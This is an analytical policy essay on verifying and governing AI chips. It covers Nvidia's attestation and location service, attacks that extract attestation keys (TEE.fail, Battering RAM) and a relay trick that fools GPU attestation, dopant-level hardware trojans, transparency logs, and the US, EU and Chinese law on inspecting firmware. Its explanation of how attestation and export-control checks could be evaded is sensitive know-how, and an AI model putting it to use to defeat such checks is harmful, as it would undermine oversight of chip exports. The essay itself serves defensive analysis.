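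Nvidia may have better evidence than this. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that the company was estimating chips' locations from their readings and from network delays. Nvidia's published guides to the agent do not describe such a check, so outsiders cannot tell whether the check uses the strict speed-of-light limit or typical internet delays, which are easier to fool. Tom's Hardware also reported that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

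Nvidia says the service now covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, a modest number compared with the hundreds of thousands in its own cloud fleet. The figure is for monitored GPUs, some of which may never have passed an integrity check. The agent accepts chips as old as Ampere, but integrity checks work only on Blackwell and newer chips. Hopper chips such as the H100 can therefore join the service without providing any signed evidence, even though they support attestation in confidential computing.

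Older chips matter because smugglers have traded in them. C4ADS, a non-profit research group, traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia hardware along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The hardware belonged to the A100, H100 and AD102 series, all from generations that Fleet Intelligence cannot attest.

Infobae notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. Reports differ on who verifies the chips. Infobae describes a tool that lets customers verify their chips' identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, whereas TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* says Nvidia verifies them. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* says only that the cloud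 companies must provide more location information for government audits.

The difference matters less because the verdict on the firmware comes from Nvidia's service either way. The US government would rely on a company that profits from the sales being audited, and Congress is examining whether that company did enough to prevent diversion. A foreign cloud company would rely on the same verdict while worrying that Nvidia was too close to the US government.

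Even if both trusted Nvidia's intentions, the result would still depend on the attestation keys staying secret, the reference values being accurate and the silicon matching its design.

### When an attestation key leaks

Anyone who obtains a chip's attestation key can sign false reports that pass the verifier's signature checks.

In 2025, Wiretap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail showed that this can happen on servers at low cost. Wiretap and Battering RAM affected Intel servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extended the Wiretap work to servers with current memory. All three required physical access to the machine. They targeted the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD processors, the protected areas in which encrypted virtual machines run.

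Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built their equipment for under $1,000, largely from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with full trusted status, and with one of these keys they could sign reports for unprotected programs. They also extracted a secret signing key from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 generation, which had a new defence against earlier attacks of this kind.

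Intel told the researchers that firmware updates cannot remove the underlying weakness from existing processors. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, which lets an observer learn from repetitions. An earlier Intel design for PCs varied the result, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, and servers need to protect up to a terabyte.

Both companies replied on 28 October 2025 that the attack fell outside the protection they promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice says the research does not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope. The replies match both vendors' earlier statements. They designed the protection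 for data centres whose operators guard the machines, and a cloud customer can often choose an operator that guards them well.

A regulator checking on a chip's owner cannot make that choice, because the owner is the suspect and has physical access to the machine, often for years.

None of these attacks extracted a key from an Nvidia GPU. The equipment sat between a server's processor and its removable memory modules, whereas an H100's memory is sealed inside the same package as the chip. Gu and colleagues consider attacks that open the package difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia excludes them from the attacks it promises to resist.

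TEE.fail describes an attack that nevertheless passed Nvidia's attestation while running a workload without protection, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. This worked because the customer relies on the protected virtual machine to check the GPU and to send work only to that GPU. A forged Intel report made an unprotected program look like a protected virtual machine, so the GPU's report, though genuine, no longer showed where the work was running.

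This trick works less well against a location check with a strict time limit, because a reply relayed from a distant chip arrives late. An integrity check without such a limit, like the one Nvidia describes for Fleet Intelligence, shows only that the chip exists somewhere and can be reached.

The number of keys an attacker needs also depends on the attacker's goal. One stolen key may be enough to deceive cloud customers, since the thief can sign any number of false reports with it. A regulator who expects a separate reply from every exported chip is harder to fool, because each key can stand in for only one chip. The smuggler with 2,400 chips in Malaysia would need 2,400 keys. If extracting each key took a day of skilled work and risked breaking an expensive chip, smuggling might stop being worthwhile.

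An attack that needs only software would be worse, since it could be repeated across a whole data centre with little extra effort. In 2026 Shen and Qin demonstrated one on AMD's Milan server processors, extracting the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD can normally respond to a flaw by issuing new firmware, which gives the chip a new key, but someone with the root secret could presumably calculate the new key too. The result shows that keeping a secret in fuses offers little protection if an attacker can make the firmware read it. Milan is not an AI chip, however, and the result does not show that Nvidia's chips have a similar flaw.

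If a chip's key leaked, Nvidia could revoke the chip's certificate, and verifiers would then reject the chip. But someone would first have to notice the leak, and a careful thief would avoid giving signs of it, such as the same chip identity appearing in two places at once.

Several organisations have responded to the 2025 attacks by checking who looks after a machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) argues that waiting for better hardware is unrealistic and proposes that a company with a well-guarded data centre sign a certificate for each processor it manages. A verifier would perform the usual attestation, then check that the processor's identity number matches a certificate from a company it trusts. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's prototype. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD can issue special attestation keys to registered cloud companies.

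This should work well for cloud customers, but it assumes that the company in charge of the machine is honest, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the company's own machines. For export control it would also be circular, because the regulator wants to use the key to learn where the chip is, and the proposed defence of the key depends on already knowing that the chip is somewhere safe.

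### Making reference values public

An outsider can use a stolen key to get a false pass from the verifier, and the vendor could get one by supplying dishonest reference values. If Nvidia signed a special firmware build for one customer's chips, it could also add the build's fingerprint to the manifest it sends that customer. The customer's own verifier would then pass the build.

A public transparency log makes this much harder to do in secret. The vendor can add entries to the log but cannot remove or alter them without being caught. Laurie, Langley and Kasper of Google set out the best-known version in *Certificate Transparency* (2013), after an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google's websites. A firmware log would contain the fingerprint of every version the vendor releases.

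The log condenses all its entries into one number. Suppose it has four entries with fingerprints *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and H is the fingerprint function. The log's operator fingerprints the entries in pairs, then fingerprints the results:

root = H( H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*) )

The operator signs this root and publishes it. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator supplies *d* and H(*a*, *b*), and anyone can then recalculate the root and compare it with the published one. Each doubling of the log adds one number to the proof, so the proof for a log with a million entries contains about 20 numbers. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

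A vendor might still keep two logs and show a different one to each audience. People can catch this only by comparing signed roots. If a cloud company in Malaysia and a university in Brazil hold different signed roots for logs of the same length, they have proof, which anyone can check, that the vendor kept two logs.

Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. In *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), Apple committed to recording the fingerprint of all the code on those servers in a public log. Before sending a request, the user's phone encrypts it so that only servers running logged software can read it, which excludes any server running a secret build.

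Apple also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of adding it to the log. It includes the start-up code and the firmware of the security processor in readable form, which it had not done for any earlier product. Apple also releases source code for some of the most security-critical parts, provides tools for running the software on a Mac, and pays researchers who find serious flaws.

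This is far more than Nvidia offers. Nvidia lists services for reference values, certificate checks and access management alongside its attestation service, but no public log. It could add one at little cost. The log would reveal no trade secrets, since each entry can be just a fingerprint.

A log containing only fingerprints would still be useful. Every customer could see how many versions exist and ask why a version appeared on only one company's chips. But to learn what a version does, someone has to obtain the file and read it. Even under Apple's scheme, a phone may trust software for up to three months before outsiders can examine it. Most of the published software is in binary form, so reading it requires reverse engineering.

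Something also has to refuse software that is missing from the log. In Private Cloud Compute, the user's phone does this. An AI chip accepts any firmware with a valid vendor signature, logged or not. A regulator could reject attestation reports with unlogged fingerprints, and owners could decline to install unlogged updates, but neither can stop the chip from running unlogged firmware that arrives by another route. A future boot ROM could require proof that firmware had been logged before running it, but the owner would then have to trust the boot ROM.

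### Altered silicon

Every fingerprint in an attestation report depends on the chip's own circuits. A chip whose circuits differed from the design could run one program and report the fingerprint of another, and its keys, certificates and reference values would all look correct. The change might come from the factory, a dishonest employee or the vendor.

A chip can be opened and checked against its design. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) tested how well this works on four chips made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes, each newer than the last. One team introduced 40 small differences between the chips and the design files to stand in for malicious alterations. The other team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the files, one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a small ready-made block of a few transistors,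 from which designers assemble most digital circuits.

The second team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one on the three older chips. The three it missed were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software also raised about 500 false alarms across more than 1.5 million cells, few enough for people to check by hand.

These are encouraging results for an inspector, but the gap between those chips and an AI chip is wide. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, made with a process several generations newer than 28 nanometres, and its Blackwell successor has 208 billion. If an average cell contained ten transistors, an H100 would have the equivalent of 8 billion cells. At the false-alarm rate in the study, the software would raise

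8,000,000,000 × 500 ÷ 1,500,000 ≈ 2.7 million

false alarms for one chip. The true number could be lower, because much of the chip is memory with a very regular pattern, or higher, because the features are smaller and harder to photograph. An inspector could reduce the work by examining only the security processor and the circuits around it. But a hidden function could sit elsewhere, as the undocumented registers in Apple's iPhone chips did.

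Some alterations barely show in such images. Factories add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker and colleagues (2013) showed that changing only the dopants in a few transistors could sabotage a circuit while leaving its wiring and visible layout the same. They altered a design based on Intel's random number generator, whose output should have been as hard to guess as a random 128-bit number, and could make it as easy to guess as an attacker chose. The altered design still passed Intel's built-in test and a standard set of statistical tests. In a security processor, such a weakness could let the attacker guess keys.

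The change can be detected. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara et al., 2014) reports that laboratories can reveal dopants with an electron microscope if they prepare the chip suitably. However, an inspector has to know to look for them and has to check every part of the chip that matters.

Image comparison also cannot expose a function that the vendor hid in the design, because the chip would match its design files. An inspector would have to understand the circuit to notice anything wrong. Puschner and colleagues compared each chip with its design files and assumed that the files were trustworthy, but normally only the vendor and its manufacturing partners hold those files.

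Preparing a chip for the microscope also destroys it, so nobody can inspect the chips they intend to use. They have to inspect a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose that 1 per cent of a large shipment has been altered, and that an inspection always recognises an altered chip. Each chip chosen at random has a 99 per cent chance of being clean, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip among 300 is

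1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951

or about 95 per cent. The result doesn't depend much on the size of the shipment, which is why sampling is attractive for very large ones. It also tolerates some mistakes. If each inspection had only a 37 in 40 chance of recognising an altered chip, the overall chance would fall only to about 94 per cent. This assumes that the misses are random. If the attacker used a type of alteration that the inspectors' method never reveals, they would find nothing however many chips they destroyed.

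The sum fails completely against an attacker who alters only a few chips. Suppose five chips in a shipment of 100,000 are altered. A random sample of 300 includes 0.3 per cent of the shipment, and its chance of containing at least one of the five is

1 − 0.997^5 ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 per cent. To raise this to 95 per cent, the inspectors would have to destroy about 45,000 chips. An attacker who knew which chips were going to the sample could do better still, by sending the altered ones somewhere else.

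Whether this matters depends on what the inspectors fear. Defeating export controls through altered silicon would take thousands of altered chips to supply a large data centre, and inspecting a sample of a few hundred would probably expose the scheme. A government worried about spying or sabotage has to consider a single altered chip in the server that holds its secrets, and it can be sure about that chip only by destroying it.

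## What the law lets inspectors do

An inspector who is technically able to read a chip's firmware may still have no legal right to do so. Copyright law and the software licence mainly determine whether someone may inspect firmware without the vendor's consent. Product regulation, national security rules and trade agreements determine whether anyone can compel the vendor to show its code. A jurisdiction's law may be permissive on one question and strict on the other. EU law, for example, gives regulators stronger powers over a chip vendor than it gives the chip's owner.

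### Breaking encryption in the United States

Decompiling a program involves copying it, so it can infringe copyright. US courts have sometimes excused this as fair use. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court let a games company disassemble Sega's code because it had no other way to learn how to make compatible games.

Decrypting firmware without the copyright owner's authority may also violate section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 (17 U.S.C. § 1201). The section forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and it counts unauthorized decryption as circumvention. Appeals courts disagree about whether the circumvention must also have some connection with copyright infringement to violate the section.

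The ban therefore matters more for encrypted firmware than for readable firmware. The early version of GSP-RM, the large program that Nvidia supplies with its driver, was signed but readable, so an analyst could read the file without bypassing an access control. *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) supports this view. Lexmark's printers blocked rival toner cartridges, but the court held that this did not control access to the printer's program, because any buyer could read the program directly from the printer's memory. The same reasoning should apply to a signature check, which leaves the file readable. If Nvidia encrypts the firmware of the FSP, the processor that starts first on Hopper chips, an owner who decrypted it would need an exception to the ban.

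Section 1201 contains several permanent exceptions, and five of them could matter to a firmware inspector.

| Exception | What it allows | Difficulty for someone looking for a hidden function |
|---|---|---|
| Government activity, 1201(e) | Authorised investigation, intelligence and information security work by US federal, state or local officials and their contractors | Foreign governments cannot use it, and its information security part covers only government computers |
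| Interoperability, 1201(f) | Analysis by a program's lawful user, solely to make an independently created program work with it | The purpose is different |
| Encryption research, 1201(g) | Study of flaws in encryption, after a good-faith attempt to get permission | It concerns the encryption, not what the encrypted program does |
| Personal information, 1201(i) | Finding and disabling undisclosed collection of data about a person's online activities | A chip's location is probably not a person's online activity |
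| Security testing, 1201(j) | Good-faith testing for security flaws with the computer owner's permission | The testing must break no other law, and publishing the results can count against the tester |

The interoperability exception is useful to people who write open-source drivers, but the Copyright Office has read it narrowly. According to Project DISCO, a technology policy site, the Office decided in 2010 that the exception did not cover iPhone owners who wanted to install apps from outside Apple's store, because somebody else had done the reverse engineering. On that reading, the exception would not protect an owner who used another person's analysis to break the same lock.

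### The security research exemption

The Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions, which last three years. The one for security research is the most useful to a firmware inspector. Its current text, in the Federal Register (2024), took effect on 28 October 2024 and sets these conditions:

- The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully, or have permission from the computer's owner or operator.
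- The sole purpose must be good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability.
- The researcher must work in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- The researcher must use the results primarily to make that class of device, or its users, safer or more secure, and must not handle them in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

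A researcher who meets these conditions does not need the vendor's permission. Publication is also easier to justify under this exemption than under the permanent exception for security testing, which favours results used only for the owner's security or shared directly with the developer. *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, from a law clinic at the University of Colorado, quotes an earlier version of the exemption that applied only if the research broke no other law. Under the current text, a researcher who breaks another law can still qualify, but remains liable under that law.

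The main uncertainty for governance is what counts as a security flaw. A password that lets a stranger shut down a data centre clearly is one. But an owner might want to know whether the firmware counts arithmetic operations, or whether the vendor could switch off the chip. If the function worked as intended, the vendor could argue that the owner was looking for an unwelcome feature rather than a flaw. The owner could reply that any undisclosed control over a machine is a vulnerability for the person who depends on it, and the exemption's text does not settle the dispute.

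The Copyright Office has been somewhat reluctant to exempt research done for purposes other than security. In 2024, it refused to exempt "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* concludes that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for good-faith AI research that isn't about security. That dispute was about AI systems, not chips, but a court might make the same distinction in a case about firmware.

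The exemption also covers only the act of circumvention. Section 1201 separately bans trafficking in tools designed mainly for circumvention, and the Librarian cannot lift that ban. A university could therefore decrypt firmware and publish its findings, but publishing the decryption program would be riskier. Code-hosting sites receive complaints about such tools. GitHub received more claims of DMCA circumvention in 2025 than in any earlier year it has reported on, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). GitHub attributed this to a few very large takedowns, so the increase is weak evidence of a wider crackdown.

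The exemption will probably survive the next rulemaking. The Copyright Office lists security research among the exemptions on *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*. The Office has reviewed 43 renewal petitions, and the Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, according to *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Renewal would extend the security exemption from October 2027 to October 2030.

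The Office is also considering new and expanded exemptions. First comments are due on 7 December 2026, opposing comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The deadline for proposing a new exemption was 24 August 2026, so an exemption for checking undisclosed controls in chips would normally have to wait for the 2030 cycle unless a current proposal covers it.

### Trade secrets and Nvidia's licences

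US trade secret law restricts inspectors less. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 forbids acquiring secrets by improper means, such as theft or breach of a duty of secrecy, but its definition of improper means expressly excludes reverse engineering. Someone who buys a chip lawfully may therefore take it apart to learn what it contains. Another US law lets people copy a chip's circuit layout to analyse or evaluate it, which would cover much of the microscope work needed to compare a chip with its design.

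A contract can take away much of this freedom. Nvidia sells the GPU but only licenses the software. The software licence that Nvidia (2026) issued in May covers its confidential computing products, among others. Under this licence, customers "may not reverse engineer, decompile, disassemble Software components provided in binary form" or bypass any encryption, security or authentication mechanism in the software.

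Nvidia's driver licence has similar bans and also forbids users to translate firmware "into any other architecture or language". A vendor could argue that decompiling counts as translation. A firmware licence from Nvidia (2024), which Lenovo distributes, also forbids reverse engineering and circumvention, and it requires users to cover Nvidia's losses from any use outside its terms.

Losing the licence could hurt an owner more than paying damages. The driver licence ends automatically if the user breaks any term, and the user must then stop using the software. A company that decompiled one file could lose the right to run the closed software that its thousands of GPUs need. The licence also ends if the user takes part in a legal proceeding against Nvidia over the software, so an owner who asked a court to declare the inspection lawful would risk losing it too. The May 2026 licence is milder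 and normally gives a customer 30 days to fix a breach that can be fixed.

US courts have disagreed on whether licence bans on reverse engineering override the freedom copyright law allows. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), an appeals court refused to enforce a ban on disassembly that relied on a Louisiana statute, because the statute conflicted with federal copyright law. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another court enforced a software licence's ban on reverse engineering. An inspector who bought a second-hand board and copied its flash memory without accepting any licence could also argue that no contract applied.

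### What EU law lets an owner read

EU law gives software users rights that a contract cannot always remove. The main law, *Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), known as the Software Directive, gives a lawful user three possible routes to inspecting software.

Under Article 5(3), the user may observe, study and test a program to work out the ideas behind it, while loading or running it as the licence allows. The owner of a GPU could record what it sends, time its replies and see how it reacts to commands. Any contract term that takes this right away is void. However, the article does not itself permit decompiling, so under it the owner can learn only what tests from outside reveal.

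Article 6 permits decompiling if it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with the original. The user may decompile only the necessary parts, and only if the information was not already readily available. Contracts cannot remove this right, but the user may use or share the information only to make the programs work together. An engineer who found a suspicious command while writing a driver would therefore have trouble justifying its publication under Article 6 alone.

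The third route is Article 5(1), which lets a lawful buyer copy and alter a program where necessary for its intended use, "including for error correction". It was unclear whether this covered decompiling until the EU's Court of Justice decided *Top System v Belgium* (2021).

Top System, a Belgian software company, had written applications for SELOR, the office that recruits Belgian civil servants. In 2008 the two exchanged emails about problems in some of the applications. SELOR then decompiled part of Top System's software to disable a defective function, and Top System sued in 2009, arguing that the law allowed decompiling without permission only for interoperability.

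The court disagreed, ruling that a lawful buyer may decompile all or part of a program to correct errors that affect its operation, including by disabling a function. The buyer need not meet the conditions of Article 6, but may decompile only as far as the correction requires and must respect any relevant contract terms. The case concerned the 1991 directive, which the 2009 directive replaced, but SCL's *Court of Justice rules that software buyers can decompile programs* (2021) notes that the relevant provisions are the same in substance.

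Wiggin, a London law firm, explains that a contract cannot ban the buyer from correcting errors but can regulate how the buyer does it. The court gave the example of a contract that leaves repairs to the vendor. The buyer may not use the decompiled code for any purpose other than correcting errors.

The ruling helps an owner whose chip already malfunctions. If a GPU in Frankfurt stopped every Sunday for no documented reason, its owner would have a good argument for decompiling the relevant firmware and disabling whatever stops the chip, although secure boot would probably block the repaired version. An owner who only suspects a dormant off-switch has a weaker argument, and would have to decompile the firmware to find evidence that could support it. The court treated an error as a defect that makes a program malfunction, and a switch that nobody has triggered has not done that.

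EU law is less strict than section 1201 about breaking a lock on software. The Software Directive targets people who circulate tools intended solely for circumvention, or possess them for commercial purposes, but it has no general ban on circumvention itself. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets also permits people to study and take apart a product they lawfully possess, unless they are under a valid duty not to.

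### Compelling a vendor in the EU

An owner with weak rights to inspect a chip may be able to turn to a regulator with stronger ones. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Vendors must prepare technical documentation on a product's design and how they handle vulnerabilities, and normally keep it for at least ten years. A national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, can make a reasoned request for the data it needs to assess a product, including internal documents.

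The Cyber Resilience Act's provision on access does not mention source code. The EU's AI Act explicitly lets authorities demand the source code of a high-risk AI system if other evidence proves insufficient. A vendor could argue that lawmakers would have been as explicit in the Cyber Resilience Act if they had meant to grant the same power. But that Act requires authorities to protect confidential information "including source code", which suggests that its drafters expected authorities to receive some.

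A 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which also applies here, gives authorities further powers. They can require access to a product's embedded software where they need it to check compliance. They can also buy samples, even under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer them to find breaches. These powers are much broader than anything the Software Directive gives an owner, but they are still powers to check whether a product meets the EU's cybersecurity requirements. It is unclear whether an off-switch that only the vendor could operate would violate those requirements.

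The Cyber Resilience Act also requires vendors to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The vendor must also tell affected users. This duty does not cover flaws that researchers have found but nobody has exploited, or hidden functions that nobody has used.

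| Date set by the Act | What starts |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Vendors must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The main product and documentation requirements apply |

GPUs sold before December 2027 are exempt from the main requirements unless the vendor substantially modifies them afterwards. The reporting duty still covers them. Owners get no general right to see the technical documentation, but they can take their suspicions to the authority, which would then have to decide whether to investigate.

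### China's security reviews

China relies more on its power over sales. Under its Cybersecurity Review Measures, revised in 2022, operators of critical infrastructure must apply for a review before buying network products that could affect national security. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the review office, which considers, among other things, whether someone could use the product to control or disrupt that infrastructure.

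The operator must get the supplier to promise to cooperate. The supplier must also promise not to collect users' data illegally, not to control or manipulate their equipment illegally, and not to cut off supplies or necessary support without good reason. An undisclosed off-switch could break the promise about controlling equipment, and if an American law forced Nvidia to use one, the company would have to break either that law or the other country's rules.

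The measures do not give reviewers an explicit right to every vendor's source code, but reviewers hardly need one because they can reject a product they cannot assess to their satisfaction. In May 2023 the regulator announced that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed a review and that critical infrastructure operators should stop buying them. It cited serious security problems but published no technical details. The summons over Nvidia's H20 two years later also came with little public evidence. A vendor can face heavy pressure to disclose its code without ever learning what would satisfy the reviewers.

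### Trade agreements that protect source code

Some governments have promised not to demand source code in exchange for market access. Under Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, none of the three may require access to source code owned by a company from another member country as a condition for importing, selling or using the software or a product that contains it. Canada therefore could not require Nvidia to hand over its firmware source before selling GPUs there.

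The same article makes an exception that lets regulators and courts require a company to preserve source code and show it to them for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, if they guard against unauthorised disclosure. A Canadian regulator with a particular reason to suspect one GPU could probably use this exception. Demanding the source for every firmware update before approving it would be harder to defend, because it would look much more like a condition of sale, though the regulator would have some room to argue that such a review is an "examination".

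The Trans-Pacific agreement, now called the CPTPP, contains a similar ban in Article 14.17. The ban covers only mass-market software and products containing it, and excludes software used for critical infrastructure, so it may not apply to firmware for data centre GPUs. It has no general exception for investigations, but companies can negotiate access by contract, and governments can require changes to source code so that software complies with the law.

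The Trans-Pacific agreement's source code clause protects only software owned by companies from other member countries. The United States withdrew in 2017, before the agreement took effect, so Malaysia, which is a member, could demand the source code of firmware owned by Nvidia's American parent without breaching the clause.

Both agreements also let a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests, and their digital trade chapters do not apply to government procurement. A ministry buying GPUs for itself could therefore insist on reading the firmware. Neither agreement binds the EU or China. In October 2023 the United States stopped supporting a similar rule in World Trade Organization talks, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies.

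### When showing the code is an export

A vendor that wants to show its code may need its own government's permission. The US Export Administration Regulations control technology and source code as well as physical goods. If a Chinese official reads controlled source code on a locked computer in Nvidia's California offices, the regulations treat this as an export to China, even though no file was sent abroad. The same applies to a conversation that reveals controlled technology to the official.

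Whether Nvidia would need a licence depends on how the code is classified. The United States controls technology for developing and producing advanced AI chips, and it has separate rules for encryption. A short routine that signs a location reply would reveal little about how to make a GPU. The boot code and the hardware documents that explain it could together reveal much more, and a thorough inspector would want both. Nvidia might therefore be able to show a Chinese inspector the least informative parts without a licence but need one for the rest.

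The rules also restrict who can work for an independent laboratory. If Nvidia and the Chinese regulator agreed to use a laboratory in Singapore, letting a Chinese engineer there read controlled source code could require a US licence, even though the code never entered China. A laboratory without Chinese staff would avoid this problem, but the regulator would have less reason to trust it.

The export regulations generally do not control published information, meaning information that anyone can obtain and freely pass on, although some encryption software has special rules. Nvidia might therefore find it legally easier to publish a piece of firmware to the whole world than to show it confidentially to Chinese inspectors. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also keeps the code under export control.

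The US government could grant a licence or create an exception for inspections. In a comparable case in 2020, the Commerce Department let American companies share certain technology with Huawei in standards bodies, because its restrictions were keeping those companies out of technical discussions. An exception for firmware would help, but the Chinese regulator would see only what the US government had agreed to show it.

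China also restricts what its inspectors can share. Rules in force since September 2021 require makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days, and forbid people to share undisclosed vulnerabilities with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A joint laboratory that wanted to send its findings to regulators in several countries might therefore need exceptions from both the American and Chinese governments. Britain's Huawei centre avoided the American restrictions because Huawei was showing Chinese code to British staff.

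### Three inspectors and one GPU

Suppose a data centre owner in Germany, a university in the United States and the Chinese regulator each lawfully obtain the same model of Nvidia GPU and want to know whether its firmware contains an undisclosed off-switch. GSP-RM is readable, but the FSP's firmware is encrypted.

The German owner can safely start by testing from outside, since no licence can remove that right. If the GPU malfunctions, *Top System* supports decompiling the relevant part. If it works properly, the owner has no obvious legal basis for decompiling either file just to look for a switch. Inspecting the FSP also carries a risk under German criminal law, which punishes people who get past special protection to reach data not meant for them. The owner would argue that this rule does not cover firmware inside its own machine. In 2024, the German justice ministry proposed an explicit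 exception for security research.

The greater commercial risk is losing Nvidia's software licence. Some terms from Nvidia (2024), posted by the German cloud company STACKIT, ban reverse engineering only as far as the applicable law allows. The driver licence has no such limit and is governed by Delaware law. A German court would probably treat a ban that contradicts the Software Directive's mandatory rights as void, but an American court or arbitrator is less certain to do so. The owner could avoid the dispute by asking Germany's market surveillance authority to investigate, since the authority can reverse-engineer a sample itself.

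The American university can read more. It has a reasonable fair-use argument for decompiling GSP-RM, and the security research exemption should cover decrypting the FSP's firmware if the university is looking for a switch that an attacker could use. Section 1201's criminal penalties do not apply to non-profit educational institutions. Nvidia could still sue for breach of contract if the university had accepted one of its licences, and a court would have to decide whether the licence's ban on reverse engineering was enforceable. The university would be safer publishing its findings than its decryption tool.

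Export rules can limit who at the university may work on the code, depending on how the university gets it. Foreign students can generally work on the binary in the United States, because the rule on showing code to foreigners there covers source code and technology but not compiled programs. Research that the university intends to publish is also usually free of these controls. Getting the source from Nvidia would give the university better evidence, but if Nvidia supplied it under a confidentiality agreement, the university might need a licence before a Chinese student could read it.

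The Chinese regulator faces the least risk from copyright law. It can ask a state laboratory to take the GPU apart in China, where section 1201 does not apply and the courts accept reverse engineering of lawfully obtained products as a defence to trade secret claims. The United States could respond by adding the laboratory to its Entity List, which would restrict the laboratory's access to American equipment and software. Nvidia could also withhold future help, but that would hurt its sales in China.

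The regulator can also press Nvidia for the source code, but Nvidia may need a US licence to comply. It is unsettled how much of the firmware's source code needs a licence and whether the US government would grant one for an inspection. If Nvidia refused, the regulator could not tell whether the company was hiding something or obeying US law.

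## Whether governance can rely on firmware its subjects cannot read

Neither reverse engineering nor the law reliably puts a chip's firmware in front of everyone who has to trust it. A scheme that uses this firmware for governance will usually have to work while at least one party is in the dark. A sceptic can argue in four steps that it won't:

1. A mechanism built on firmware works only if the verifier believes its reports and the owner tolerates having it.
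2. At least one of them cannot read the code.
3. Nobody can show that unreadable code is free of flaws and hidden functions.
4. Governance therefore cannot rest on the mechanism.

### Why owners might tolerate it

Owners already run this kind of firmware, and CNAS bases much of its case on that. Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the functions governance would need, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's PC to prevent cheating. Most of these customers bought the products without reading the code. A company in Malaysia that runs Nvidia GPUs already depends on signed firmware that Nvidia could change to stop them from working, so having the GPUs reply to location checks seems to require little extra trust.

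A licensing law could, however, weaken Nvidia's reasons to behave well. Disabling a customer's chips would now ruin the company's foreign sales, but under such a law it might have to do so on orders from a government the customer has no say in. The new function would also attract intruders. China summoned Nvidia over the H20 when American lawmakers had only proposed such controls, so phone buyers' and gamers' acceptance of closed firmware is a poor guide to what a rival government will accept.

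An exporter can also make buyers more willing to tolerate closed firmware by offering better access to chips. A buyer who must choose between a chip with a licence check and no chip might well accept the check. Petrie expects that licensing might let vendors sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. CNAS suggested that the US Department of Commerce promise chip firms future market access, such as easier licensing for lower-risk customers in China, if they built in certain security features. In a second report, CNAS (2024) proposed exempting exported hardware from new restrictions if it had a defined set of features.

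This bargain depends on ordinary chips being scarce. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from a US think tank, reports that in January 2026 the US government moved sales of H200 chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Officials could in principle use such reviews to ask for firmware that does more. But a buyer who can get an ordinary H200 has less reason to accept a restricted one.

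### Why someone usually stays in the dark

Vendors choose to keep their firmware closed, and they sometimes make exceptions, as AMD and Intel did for Google. The US government could ask Nvidia for a similar exception before relying on a location check. Petrie recommends that independent auditors and testers examine any licensing firmware, because manufacturers may put low costs and avoiding disruption to customers first. Owners may also be able to understand more of the binaries themselves as AI models improve.

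These remedies tend to help one party at a time. If American officials read Nvidia's source code and approve it, the operators of a data centre in China learn only that the US government is satisfied, which might worry them more. The sceptic is right that, between unfriendly states, at least one side will not know what the firmware does unless both can read the same code and check that their chips run it.

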